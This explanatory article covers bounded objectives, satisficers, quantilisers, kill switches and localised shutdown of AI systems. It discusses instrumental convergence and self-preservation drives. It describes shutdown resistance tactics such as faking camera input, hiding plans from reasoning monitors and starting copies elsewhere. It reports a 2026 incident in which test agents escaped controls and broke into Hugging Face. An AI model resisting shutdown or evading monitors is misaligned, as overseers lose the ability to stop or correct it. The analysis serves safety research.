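# Bounded objectives, stopping points and kill switches for AI systems, and the limits of localised shutdown

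## What it means to give an AI task a stopping point

A stopping point defines when an AI system's work is over. Ordinary software usually has an obvious one. For example, a program that sorts a list stops when the list is sorted. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, may have no such point. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to supply one, either by writing a limit into the goal or by keeping the means to switch the system off from outside. In practice the two go together, because someone or something has to measure the work to know when to switch the system off.

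An AI asked to paint one car pink should do that and then stop. This example comes from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

Even a job this small has several parts. The objective is the rule that scores outcomes, for instance 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. The system has no direct access to the car's colour, so it measures and optimises a proxy instead of what people want. Here the proxy might be the share of pink pixels in a camera image. A stopping condition is a stated, checkable state in which the system must stop work, such as when the camera shows 90% of the bodywork pink or an hour has passed. A monitor measures the system's behaviour or progress and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. It could be a second camera with its own software or a person in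 the paint shop.

A robot can easily satisfy a proxy without doing what its designers intended. If a camera measures whether a car has been painted pink, a sheet of pink film over the lens produces a perfect score and leaves the car white. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the same fault in a chess robot. If the robot's score is the number in its internal win counter, a sub-program can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the score in terms of events in the world instead of the counter. That helps, but a painting robot still has to learn about the world through some instrument, and the instrument can be wrong.

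### Why the painting may not stop

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, the average score over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If it gets one point per pink car, it has no reason to stop at the first car or the thousandth. The result is runaway optimisation, in which the agent keeps acting, with ever more effort and material, long after the person who gave the order would have wanted it to stop.

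The obvious fix is a bounded objective, a goal whose score has a ceiling or a target range, so that beyond some point more of the measured quantity does not raise the score. The 1-or-0 rule for the car is bounded because a second pink car adds nothing. *Task goal*, a related reference entry, sets a stricter standard: a goal counts as a task only if it can be satisfied as fully as possible within a limited space and time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails this standard, and so, less obviously, does the 1-or-0 rule when a maximiser pursues it.

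A system that maximises its expected score will keep working after it has painted the car pink, because it can't be certain that it succeeded. The camera shows a pink car after the first coat, but the camera might be faulty or the system's memory corrupt. Suppose the system puts the probability that the car is pink at 0.999, which makes its expected score 0.999. A second coat or a second camera would raise both to 0.9999, so the system takes that step for a gain of 0.0009. If each further step cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, the tenth step adds less than a trillionth of a point. The system still takes it, because the expected score remains slightly below its maximum and the score doesn't penalise effort.

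*Task goal* illustrates the same problem with the broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which keeps pouring water into a cauldron that already looks full. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks the count repeatedly and gathers more resources for further checks. Bostrom notes that this continues only while no other action has a higher expected score and using the extra resources sacrifices nothing that matters to the agent. A real paint robot does face trade-offs, but its designer decides whether they enter its objective.

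One possible solution is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold. *Task goal* proposes the rule "fill the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability". In the car example, a satisficer may stop after a first coat that gives 0.999 confidence. But it doesn't have to, as Arbital points out, because an extravagant plan with 0.99999999 confidence also meets the threshold. The rule also allows a plan in which the satisficer builds a maximiser to do the job. Other designs, such as the quantiliser (an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of ordinary actions), are attempts to reduce this problem. Even if a system's overall goal is bounded, it may contain a routine that saves memory "as far as possible", and that routine has no stopping point.

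There is still a modest case for bounded tasks. *Task AGI* lists several advantages of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system competent across most kinds of work) that only carries out limited orders. It can check with its user before and during the job, and it needs no more power than the job requires. Its designers have to describe one job safely, which is easier than describing everything people value. The entry estimates that this might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

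### Staying on and gathering resources

Extra coats of paint do little harm, but other ways of raising the expected score are more worrying. If someone cuts the power halfway through the first coat, the car stays white. A system that plans ahead and scores outcomes only by the car's colour therefore has a reason to keep the power on.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the argument with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to prevent the loss of power, because it can't play without power. By the same reasoning, it should try to get more resources, resist changes to its goal, copy itself and improve its algorithms. Omohundro applies the argument to nearly any simple goal. He allows exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but regards them as irrelevant to most real systems.

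Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and named the idea instrumental convergence. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. An AI system's plans can include staying on even if it has no fear of death, just as people file tax returns without any drive to do so.

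Bostrom's version of the self-preservation argument starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. An AI whose objective concerns only the colour of a car at noon has a reason to stay on until noon but none afterwards, provided that its score ignores everything after noon. The deadline does not remove its reason to avoid a shutdown that someone orders at eleven.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the thesis mathematically. Its model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a pool of resources, which some actions require and others produce. The agent picks the feasible plan that leads to the highest-scoring final state. More resources can only add feasible plans, so they never lower the best score the agent can reach. The agent will therefore take resources even from a region whose condition it is indifferent to, as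 long as doing so yields more resources than it uses and doesn't itself lower the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from their assumptions, which include an agent that always finds the best plan.

Some writers dispute the instrumental convergence thesis. Waser, cited by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, argued that cooperation is also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems should tend towards ethical conduct. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis on randomly selected desires and found a narrower set of tendencies than Bostrom's list, including biases towards preserving one's desires and towards leaving less to chance. The thesis is best read as a reason to expect interference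 from capable planners unless designers act to remove the incentive. Experiments are needed to establish how existing models behave.

Omohundro observes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running, and that a system seeking protection would spread its copies out. Bostrom goes further, arguing that because software can move between machines and duplicate itself exactly, the survival of a particular copy may have little instrumental value so long as something with the same goal keeps running. An operator who shuts down one copy may therefore meet no resistance but achieve very little.

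### The emergency stop on a machine

Kill switches come from machinery, where engineers distinguish between stopping a machine because the work is done and stopping it because somebody is in danger. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, generally requires both. The normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill, after which the energy supply to the moving parts must go off. The emergency stop has to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. (A third type, the operational stop, leaves the power on during a pause, on condition that something checks that the machine stays still.)

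ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protections such as fire suppression. The machine must then stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart it. Under the standard, the design should also let a person press the button without first considering the consequences. This makes the button usable by a panicking operator, but it is hard to reproduce for an AI system that many other people's work depends on.

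Neither text lets a manufacturer rely on an emergency stop alone. The Regulation calls emergency stop devices "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a saw with an emergency stop still needs a guard over the blade.

Other provisions also carry over to AI rather well. ISO gives each emergency stop a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery it governs. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, the span may be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group, and people at the button must be able to tell which. The Regulation adds that where machines work together, the stop must also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. It also requires that if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. For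 machinery in general, nothing may prevent a stop once someone has commanded it.

### Kill switches without a single plug

Applied to AI, a kill switch is any mechanism for quickly halting a running system or cutting off its ability to act. There is no single switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers at once. Kill switches are instead partial and work at different levels. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. At the hardware level, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should be designed to run only with a valid licence.

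Each of these is a veto point, a physical or institutional place where one party can stop the system by acting or by withholding something it needs. In the pink-car job, the owner of the paint shop can cut the electricity, the cloud provider can close the account the software runs on, and the paint supplier can decline to deliver.

A localised shutdown applies to one copy, chip, account, building or network link rather than to everywhere the system runs. Suppose one copy of the painting system runs in the shop and another runs in a cloud account, ordering supplies. The cloud copy has also started a sub-agent, a separate program that does part of the work, to hire a contractor. Cutting the shop's electricity stops only the shop copy, so the contractor still arrives the next morning to paint. In machinery terms, the stop button's span of control is smaller than the whole system, and the button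 isn't marked to show this.

These concerns were largely theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped their intended controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Within days of the disclosure, two members of the US House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to require kill switches for the most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

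### What has to hold for the stop to work

A safety case that rests on a limited task and an off switch depends on five claims:

1. The limit is right.
2. The measurement is true.
3. The alarm comes in time.
4. The stop reaches everything that is running.
5. The system does not interfere.

A task with a stopping point can still go wrong if the instruction is too vague. A system told to paint "a car" could paint the neighbour's. The task can also go wrong if the check for completion is unreliable, for example if a film over the camera lens makes an unpainted car look painted.

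An old worry is that people may react too slowly to control a machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after the car has hit it. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company made this judgement in hindsight, when it already knew what the attack looked like.

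Monitoring also has to detect a problem before it can raise an alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these are not detection rates for everyday use.

As a rough estimate, if each of the five claims held with 95% probability, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time. For all five to hold 99% of the time, each would need to hold about 99.8% of the time. If the monitor raised the alarm in only half of cases and the other four claims stayed at 95%, the chance that all five hold would drop to about 41%. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an attentive person can press the button even where the stated limit was wrong.

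It is too optimistic in another respect. An AI system differs most from a saw on the fourth and fifth claims. In the Disney film, Mickey takes an axe to the broomstick, and *Task goal* describes what follows as a failed shutdown, in which the broomstick repairs itself and sets up sub-agents that keep pouring. Shutdown resistance means ignoring, delaying, refusing or preventing a stop that an authorised person has ordered. A system capable of it can also act before the order comes, by feeding the camera a false picture, keeping its plans out of the reasoning that the monitor reads, or starting a copy in another building. The five claims then fail together, and engineers can learn little about this system from success rates they measured on a cooperative one.

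## Limits on what the agent seeks and how hard it searches

Of the five claims behind a safety case, the claim that the limit is right does the most to reduce how much depends on the others. An agent that gains nothing from making a second pink car, or from inspecting the first a tenth time, has less reason to deceive the monitor or interfere with the switch. Designers can limit the score an agent can earn, the standard it has to meet, the plans it will consider, or where and for how long it works.

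### A ceiling on the score and a price on effort

A ceiling removes the extra reward for a second pink car, but the agent still has a reason to keep checking the first. According to Arbital, an agent will use all the energy it can reach if every prospect it could secure has a slightly better one that takes a little more energy. Turning all reachable matter into pink cars would fit the 1-or-0 rule, because having that many cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one of them really is pink.

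One repair is to charge for effort. Suppose r hours of work give a success probability of 1 − e^(−kr), where k measures how fast work removes doubt. With k = 1, each hour cuts the remaining doubt to about 37% of what it was. If each hour costs λ points, the agent's expected score becomes

1 − e^(−kr) − λr

A little more work adds k·e^(−kr) per hour, which shrinks as r grows. The agent stops when that gain has fallen to the price λ, at

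r = ln(k/λ)/k

With k = 1 and λ = 0.001, the agent stops after ln 1000, or about 6.9, hours, when it is 99.9% certain. By then, its effort has taken about 0.007 points off its score. An owner could set λ from a budget. If a pink car is worth £1,000 and an hour of work costs £1, λ is 0.001. If an hour costs £20, λ is 0.02, and the agent stops after 3.9 hours with 98% certainty.

Setting λ too low has a limited effect because r depends on the logarithm of λ. Making λ a thousand times lower only doubles the work, to 13.8 hours. Setting λ too high is a more serious error, since the agent never starts once λ reaches k.

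The formula's bigger weakness is that it restrains only the costs someone has named. Suppose much of the effort goes into analysing camera images, and the agent finds it can also use a neighbouring firm's computers, which nobody priced. If borrowed hours remove doubt as well as priced ones, the agent will use every borrowed hour it can get. With five available, its priced work falls from 6.9 hours to 1.9. With seven or more, it does no priced work, so it looks thrifty in the owner's accounts.

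The effort penalty doesn't protect the off switch either. If the whole job is worth about 0.99 points and the penalty deducts 0.001 points for the hour it takes to secure the power supply, securing it increases the agent's expected score whenever the chance of an interruption is above roughly one in a thousand.

A designer could try to cover the harms that the objective doesn't name by adding a low-impact penalty, which penalises every change the agent makes to the world beyond the job. Arbital warns that the agent would still be a maximiser. It would push the penalty as close to zero as it could, and a search that hard tends to find whatever flaw the measure of impact contains. Arbital therefore also proposes mild optimisation, which limits the search itself so that the agent settles for a fairly low impact, just as it settles for being fairly certain that the car is pink.

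### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer can still choose an extravagant plan, because its threshold sets only a minimum. If it can rewrite its own code, one such plan is to become a maximiser.

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. A maximiser's expected score is therefore at least as high as a satisficer's, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. So, the argument goes, if a satisficer can reach its threshold by working through a plan, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and then working through the plan. Working out a complicated plan may take a lot of effort, while the conversion might take a few lines of code, so an agent that accepts the first adequate option it finds could come across the conversion early.

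Strictly, this shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. A satisficer whose present course already meets its threshold has no reason to prefer the change, but in some cases it does have a reason. Suppose it needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it may take 9 at once or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer that takes the first adequate offer will accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and so expects 9. To meet its threshold, the satisficer must either become a maximiser before the toss or commit in advance to the strategy a maximiser would follow.

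Some of the disagreement about satisficers is about where to put the ceiling. An agent that requires an average of at least 9 paperclips can accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million, because the average is 10, even though it will almost certainly end up with none. If the ceiling applies to the paperclips themselves, so that the score is min(paperclips, 9), the gamble is worth only 0.000009, and the agent makes nine paperclips instead. This agent already maximises its capped score, so it would gain nothing by converting itself into a maximiser of that score, and it will keep counting its nine paperclips.

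A designer can combine the two by having the agent accept any plan whose expected capped score is at least 8.9. That rules out the gamble and removes the need for endless counting. But it does not determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, and with a capable agent some of those plans will be drastic.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer's rule allows a maximising successor as well as a satisficing one. A satisficer could start maximising without dramatic self-modification, since at many points inside a program "take the highest-ranked option" is as easy to write as "take any option that passes". I expect ordinary software to contain many steps that take the highest-ranked option, most of them harmless. Arbital's concern is with those that steer something important.

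Earlier theorems had linked power-seeking to agents that choose the best available option. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli link it more broadly to retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal readily changes what it does. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans has this property.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent is off in one and running in the other nine. Each outcome has a different score, and a satisficer accepts any of the top three. Across all the ways of assigning the scores, the "off" outcome falls outside the top three 70% of the time, and the agent never chooses it. In the other 30% it is one of three acceptable outcomes, and the agent chooses it a third of the time. The satisficer therefore ends up off in 10% of cases overall. A maximiser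 would also end up off in 10%, so accepting less than the best doesn't change how often the agent ends up off.

However, an agent choosing at random among the ten outcomes would also end up switched off 10% of the time. The figure depends on how the example counts outcomes, and designers don't set goals by randomly assigning scores to outcomes. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that theorems of this family don't establish the version of instrumental convergence that arguments for existential risk need. It still seems safe to conclude that a threshold alone gives no reason to expect the agent to choose a quiet plan, so something else must determine which plan it chooses.

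### Drawing from what people ordinarily do

The quantiliser uses a record of ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, designed it. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution, for instance the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, in proportion to the original weights. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over everything people might conceivably do.

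Suppose the base distribution for the pink car comes from watching human painters, and q is 0.1. To keep the numbers readable, I have made the drastic plan far more common than it would be among real painters.

| Plan | Share of painters | Chance of a pink car | Maximiser picks it | 0.1-quantiliser picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the job off | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One coat by brush | 50% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
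| One coat by spray gun | 20% | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |
| Two coats by spray gun | 9.99% | 0.99 | 0% | 99.9% |
| Take over the paint factory | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 100% | 0.1% |

The quantiliser raises the average success rate from 74% to 99%. It also makes the factory plan ten times as likely as it was among painters, which is the largest increase that q = 0.1 allows.

For the proof, let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions below the top fraction get zero probability. Actions inside it have a combined base probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Carey (2019) states this as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*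 Now let c(a) be any non-negative cost, including one that nobody thought to write down. The quantiliser's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a), which is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q, the base distribution's expected cost divided by q.

The bound is attractive because nobody has to specify the harm, which is where the penalty on effort failed. Suppose people cause a particular disaster once in a million choices. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the agent chooses. Over 1,000 independent choices at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the people whose choices it draws on. Over 10,000 choices, the agent's chance rises to 63%.

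Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee under the same conditions. If a rule makes an agent more than 1/q times as likely as people to take some action, that action might cause all the hidden harm. Carey uses this to criticise the common practice of adding an imitation reward to the task reward. An agent that maximises the sum still tends to settle on one action, and when it chooses from a continuous range of actions, there is no limit to the hidden harm it can cause.

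The result suggests a way to choose q. If the painters' hidden costs average 0.001 points per job, the guaranteed score is the quantiliser's expected score minus 0.001/q. For the plans in the table, pure imitation guarantees 0.742 and q = 0.1 guarantees 0.980. Lowering q to 0.01 barely improves the expected score but reduces the guarantee to 0.890. However, the calculation needs a figure for costs that are assumed to be hidden. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same problem and compares the acceptable level of risk to a knob that an operator can keep turning for better performance until the system fails, possibly without much warning.

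The guarantee also depends on a known limit to how good the effects left out of the score can be, although those effects can be very bad. For example, some human painters will stop work to deal with a solvent leak. If the score counts only pink cars, a quantiliser may filter those painters out and lose a benefit the score doesn't record. Carey shows that if unrecorded benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the unrecorded harm has a known limit but the benefit doesn't, either optimising outright or imitating does better than anything in between.

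Carey tried the method on three simple control tasks, each with a deliberately faulty score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for moving right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. On all three, the optimisers got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilisers did better at it.

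The results were mixed against plain imitation. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is a fair summary of the comparison with the optimisers but overstates the results against the imitators. The experiments are also small, with five runs per method, and the quantilisers only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

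Getting a suitable base distribution is a separate problem. The distribution has to cover the situations the agent will meet and contain good actions often enough for the quantiliser to select them. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves almost nothing to select from. Treating every possible plan as equally likely is worse, because that distribution contains no information about what people regard as normal. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilisers of this kind.

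Language models that imitate human text are a more practical source of plans. An operator could draw 100 plans from such a model and keep the highest-scoring one. The chance that a given plan is chosen is at most 100 times the chance of drawing it once, so the bound for q = 0.01 still holds. But a cure that one scientist in a billion would propose takes about a billion draws to find, and the bound then allows every other rare event to become up to a billion times more likely. I think this is the most damaging objection for anyone who wants superhuman results. It hardly matters for the pink car, because that job only requires a competent painter.

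Repetition causes another difficulty, as MIRI acknowledges in its summary. Suppose painters skip the check for solvent fumes on 1% of mornings, and skipping it gets the car finished sooner. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh each morning can skip the check every morning. Ten omissions in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10^20 if painters decided independently each day, but they are certain with this quantiliser. The daily bound still holds, but it gives little protection if the harm comes from repeated exposure. The agent could instead choose one policy for the whole ten days, which restores the original bound, but the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations they have to cover.

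Sources differ on whether a quantiliser would keep its own limits. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will rarely hand over to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. Arbital describes this as the key advance over satisficing. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, because the protection comes entirely from the base distribution. Delegating to a powerful optimiser may have looked bizarre in 2015, but programmers now routinely hand work to AI agents, so a distribution drawn from their behaviour would include plenty of delegation.

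*Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, calls the design more a theoretical tool than something practical to build. That seems right for the full version, though best-of-100 sampling is easy enough to run.

### Work that ends when the operator leaves

A time limit leaves the agent free to maximise, but only within a short period. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a learning agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets it tasks and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

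The room matters as much as the deadline because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who must leave the room to act there. By the time the operator leaves, the agent has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so it has no reason to seek money or influence outside the room.

An agent that learns about its surroundings could still come to believe, wrongly, that its reward depends on something outside the room, and that belief might fit everything it has seen. Cohen and colleagues address this by penalising explanations that need a lot of computer memory. Their Space Requirements Assumption holds that any accurate explanation that ties reward to the outside world needs more memory than the true one, because it has to represent more of the world. Given this assumption, they prove that an agent with a severe enough penalty almost certainly settles on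 harmless explanations eventually. They also prove that the agent eventually earns reward at least as well as a human.

As evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard, a result they present as a proof of concept. The theorem gives no firm guarantee about the period before the agent settles down. They argue informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. They acknowledge that the algorithm as defined is far too demanding to run.

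I think the strongest objection is that the operator may leave the room with an answer that is convincing but wrong, because the agent's reward depends on convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best case against its earlier proposal. They are more concerned that the agent might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. They reply that it could carry out a threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

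That reply depends on a clear-headed operator and a room that really is sealed. The design also makes the agent less useful. BoMAI could write excellent instructions for painting a car but couldn't do the painting itself. An agent that orders supplies or repairs software has to affect the outside world before its score is final, so the argument doesn't cover it.

*Self-shutdown AI*, a forum post, proposes a system whose goal is to be shut down as soon as possible. A program shuts it down once it delivers a valid solution. If the system escapes, it should use its freedom to trigger the shutdown, which would reveal the flaw in its containment. This assumes that the system adopts the goal and that triggering the switch is the easiest way to achieve it. The post gives the counterexample of a system that builds another AI to find out how to shut itself down.

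### Limits on what the system is able to do

All these designs depend on the agent's goal or decision rule being what its designers intended. A proposal called Bounded AI tries to avoid this dependence by limiting the system's abilities. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz, describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, in which a system is good enough at some things to be very valuable but too weak at others to cause damage that nobody can contain or interrupt.

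Each system would come with a specification of how large its effects can get, both inside and outside its chosen domain, and how readily people can interrupt them. The assurance of interruption has to be stronger when the limit on size is less certain. Mateusz wants tighter limits outside the domain, where operators usually have less control.

One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough about computing to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party checks each experiment before it runs. Mateusz discusses a more eccentric proposal in which developers train a scientific AI entirely in Sumerian, and a weaker system translates only the medical passages. If the scientific AI escaped, its Sumerian would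 stand out on the internet.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can be very useful without broad abilities. The argument is weaker for general assistants. Mateusz pointed to the uneven skills of language models in early 2025, such as a model that could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. These gaps were a by-product of training, and developers have strong commercial reasons to close them.

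The most doubtful assumption is that useful skills can be separated from dangerous ones. For a software-writing agent, Mateusz lists software engineering as a required capability and the ability to insert backdoors as a forbidden one. But a system that is good at finding and repairing security holes would probably also know how to make them. Mateusz recognises the general problem and calls domains where these skills overlap "high-risk". OpenAI's disclosure that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face suggests that software is one of them.

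Bounded AI also assumes that harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and that operators can then step in. Mateusz admits that a sufficiently capable system might plan in ways people can't see. Another problem, raised in the discussion of the post, is that one developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. If an unrestricted system earns more, somebody will probably build it. Mateusz hopes that a profitable bounded alternative would weaken that incentive. This is possible, but the leading laboratories have so far aimed at general systems.

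### Aiming at a value instead of a minimum

Aspiration-based designs, which a group of researchers set out in 2024, limit the agent through its decision rule. A satisficer accepts any expected total at or above a threshold, so the maximum is always acceptable. An aspiration-based agent has to make the expected total equal to a chosen set point, so both too little and too much count as failure.

An agent with a target average can easily meet it in a bad way, by choosing at random between extremes. Suppose an agent can stay at home and get no apples, or walk to a market and buy either three or six, and its target is an average of five. It could buy six apples with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. Similarly, an agent told to restore the earth's pre-industrial average temperature could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the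 right average.

In each situation, the proposed algorithm calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach. It then chooses one action that would leave the agent at or below its target and another that would leave it at or above, and randomises between them so that the average meets the target. After seeing the result, it adjusts the target to fit the new situation and repeats the process. In the apple example, the agent can walk to the market every time and buy six apples with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3. The average is again five, and the agent always buys some apples.

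If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is reachable at the start, the algorithm provably hits the target on average. More importantly, a large set of policies usually meets the target exactly, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best policy or a few equivalent ones. Designers can therefore add criteria for choosing among the policies, such as low variability, little change to the surroundings or little gain in the agent's power. The satisficer lacked the rule it needed for making this choice. The designers doubt that the power-seeking results for satisficers apply to this agent, because it doesn't choose at random among acceptable plans.

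Safety now depends mostly on those criteria, which are still under development. Measuring how much power a plan gives an agent, for instance, may require counting more future situations than any computer can handle. Another objection applies to every bounded objective. An agent that aims for exactly a trillion paperclips may still have good reason to stop people from switching it off at half a trillion. One of the researchers replied that the system should reject such a task because it conflicts with other people's goals, and that for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. On that view, a safe system needs a way to judge tasks as well as a target value.

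The guarantee also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the parts of the system that learn. The researchers exclude designs in which a single large neural network learns how to choose. Today's language models are largely networks of that kind, so if they keep to a target at all, it is because of their training and instructions.

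## Target ranges, and whether language models keep to them

A set-point objective scores each outcome by its distance from the target, which discourages the apple buyer's gamble between six apples and none. Suppose the target is five apples and the loss is the square of the distance from it. The gamble then has an expected loss of 5, even though it averages five apples, while always buying six has a loss of only 1.

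The idea of a target range comes from homeostasis, the way a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and water within healthy limits. Too much of either is as dangerous as too little. Roland Pihlakas argues that designers should give AI systems goals with target ranges like these in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*.

### A penalty on both sides

For each goal, let x be the measured value, t the set point and w a weight for the goal's importance. The agent's score is then

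−w₁(x₁ − t₁)² − w₂(x₂ − t₂)² − …

with one term for each goal. The highest possible score is zero, which requires every quantity to be exactly on target.

Suppose the coat on the pink car should be 100 micrometres thick. If it is too thin, the old colour shows through, and if it is too thick, the paint runs.

| Thickness (micrometres) | Score capped at 100 | Set-point score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | −400 |
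| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | −400 |
| 400 | 100 | −90,000 |

Under the cap, a 400-micrometre coat scores the same as a correct one, so an agent with even a slight reason to add more paint will add it. Under the set-point score, that coat scores far worse than a bare car, which loses 10,000 points.

Squaring also changes how the agent trades one goal against another. If the agent must also keep the workshop at 20°C, and both goals have a weight of 1, it loses 36 points when the coat is 6 micrometres off and the temperature is right, but only 18 when the coat is 3 micrometres off and the temperature is 3°C off. If the loss grew only in proportion to the distance, the agent would lose 6 points either way, and could neglect one goal entirely without losing more. Pihlakas notes that other powers would work too.

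### Resting at the target

Pihlakas claims that an agent with such goals will do its job and then stop. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips, for example, would stop once the count is about right and its other goals are in range, rather than keep looking for tiny improvements.

The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a maximiser still gains by reducing its uncertainty, as it does with a capped score. If its best estimate of the paint thickness is exactly 100 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 2, the expected loss is the variance, 4 points, so it has a reason to measure again. A tolerance band, within which errors carry no penalty, would weaken that reason but not remove it while the true thickness might lie outside the band.

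Pihlakas also expects these agents to be easier to interrupt. Their designers would assume from the start that people may change the set points, which makes planning far ahead less useful. An agent with all its goals in range would have little to gain from blocking a new task. Designers could also include goals such as being agreeable to the operators and not harming them, which Pihlakas describes as a partial off switch.

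This case is stronger for jobs that end than for conditions an agent has to maintain. If someone switches off the agent that heats the workshop and the temperature falls to 10°C, the loss is 100 points for as long as the shop stays cold. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stay on every night. Pihlakas recognises part of the problem, noting that a need satisfied today can arise again tomorrow, so a goal that is limited at each moment may be unlimited over time. Whether agreeableness outweighs the loss from a cold workshop then depends on the weight given to each.

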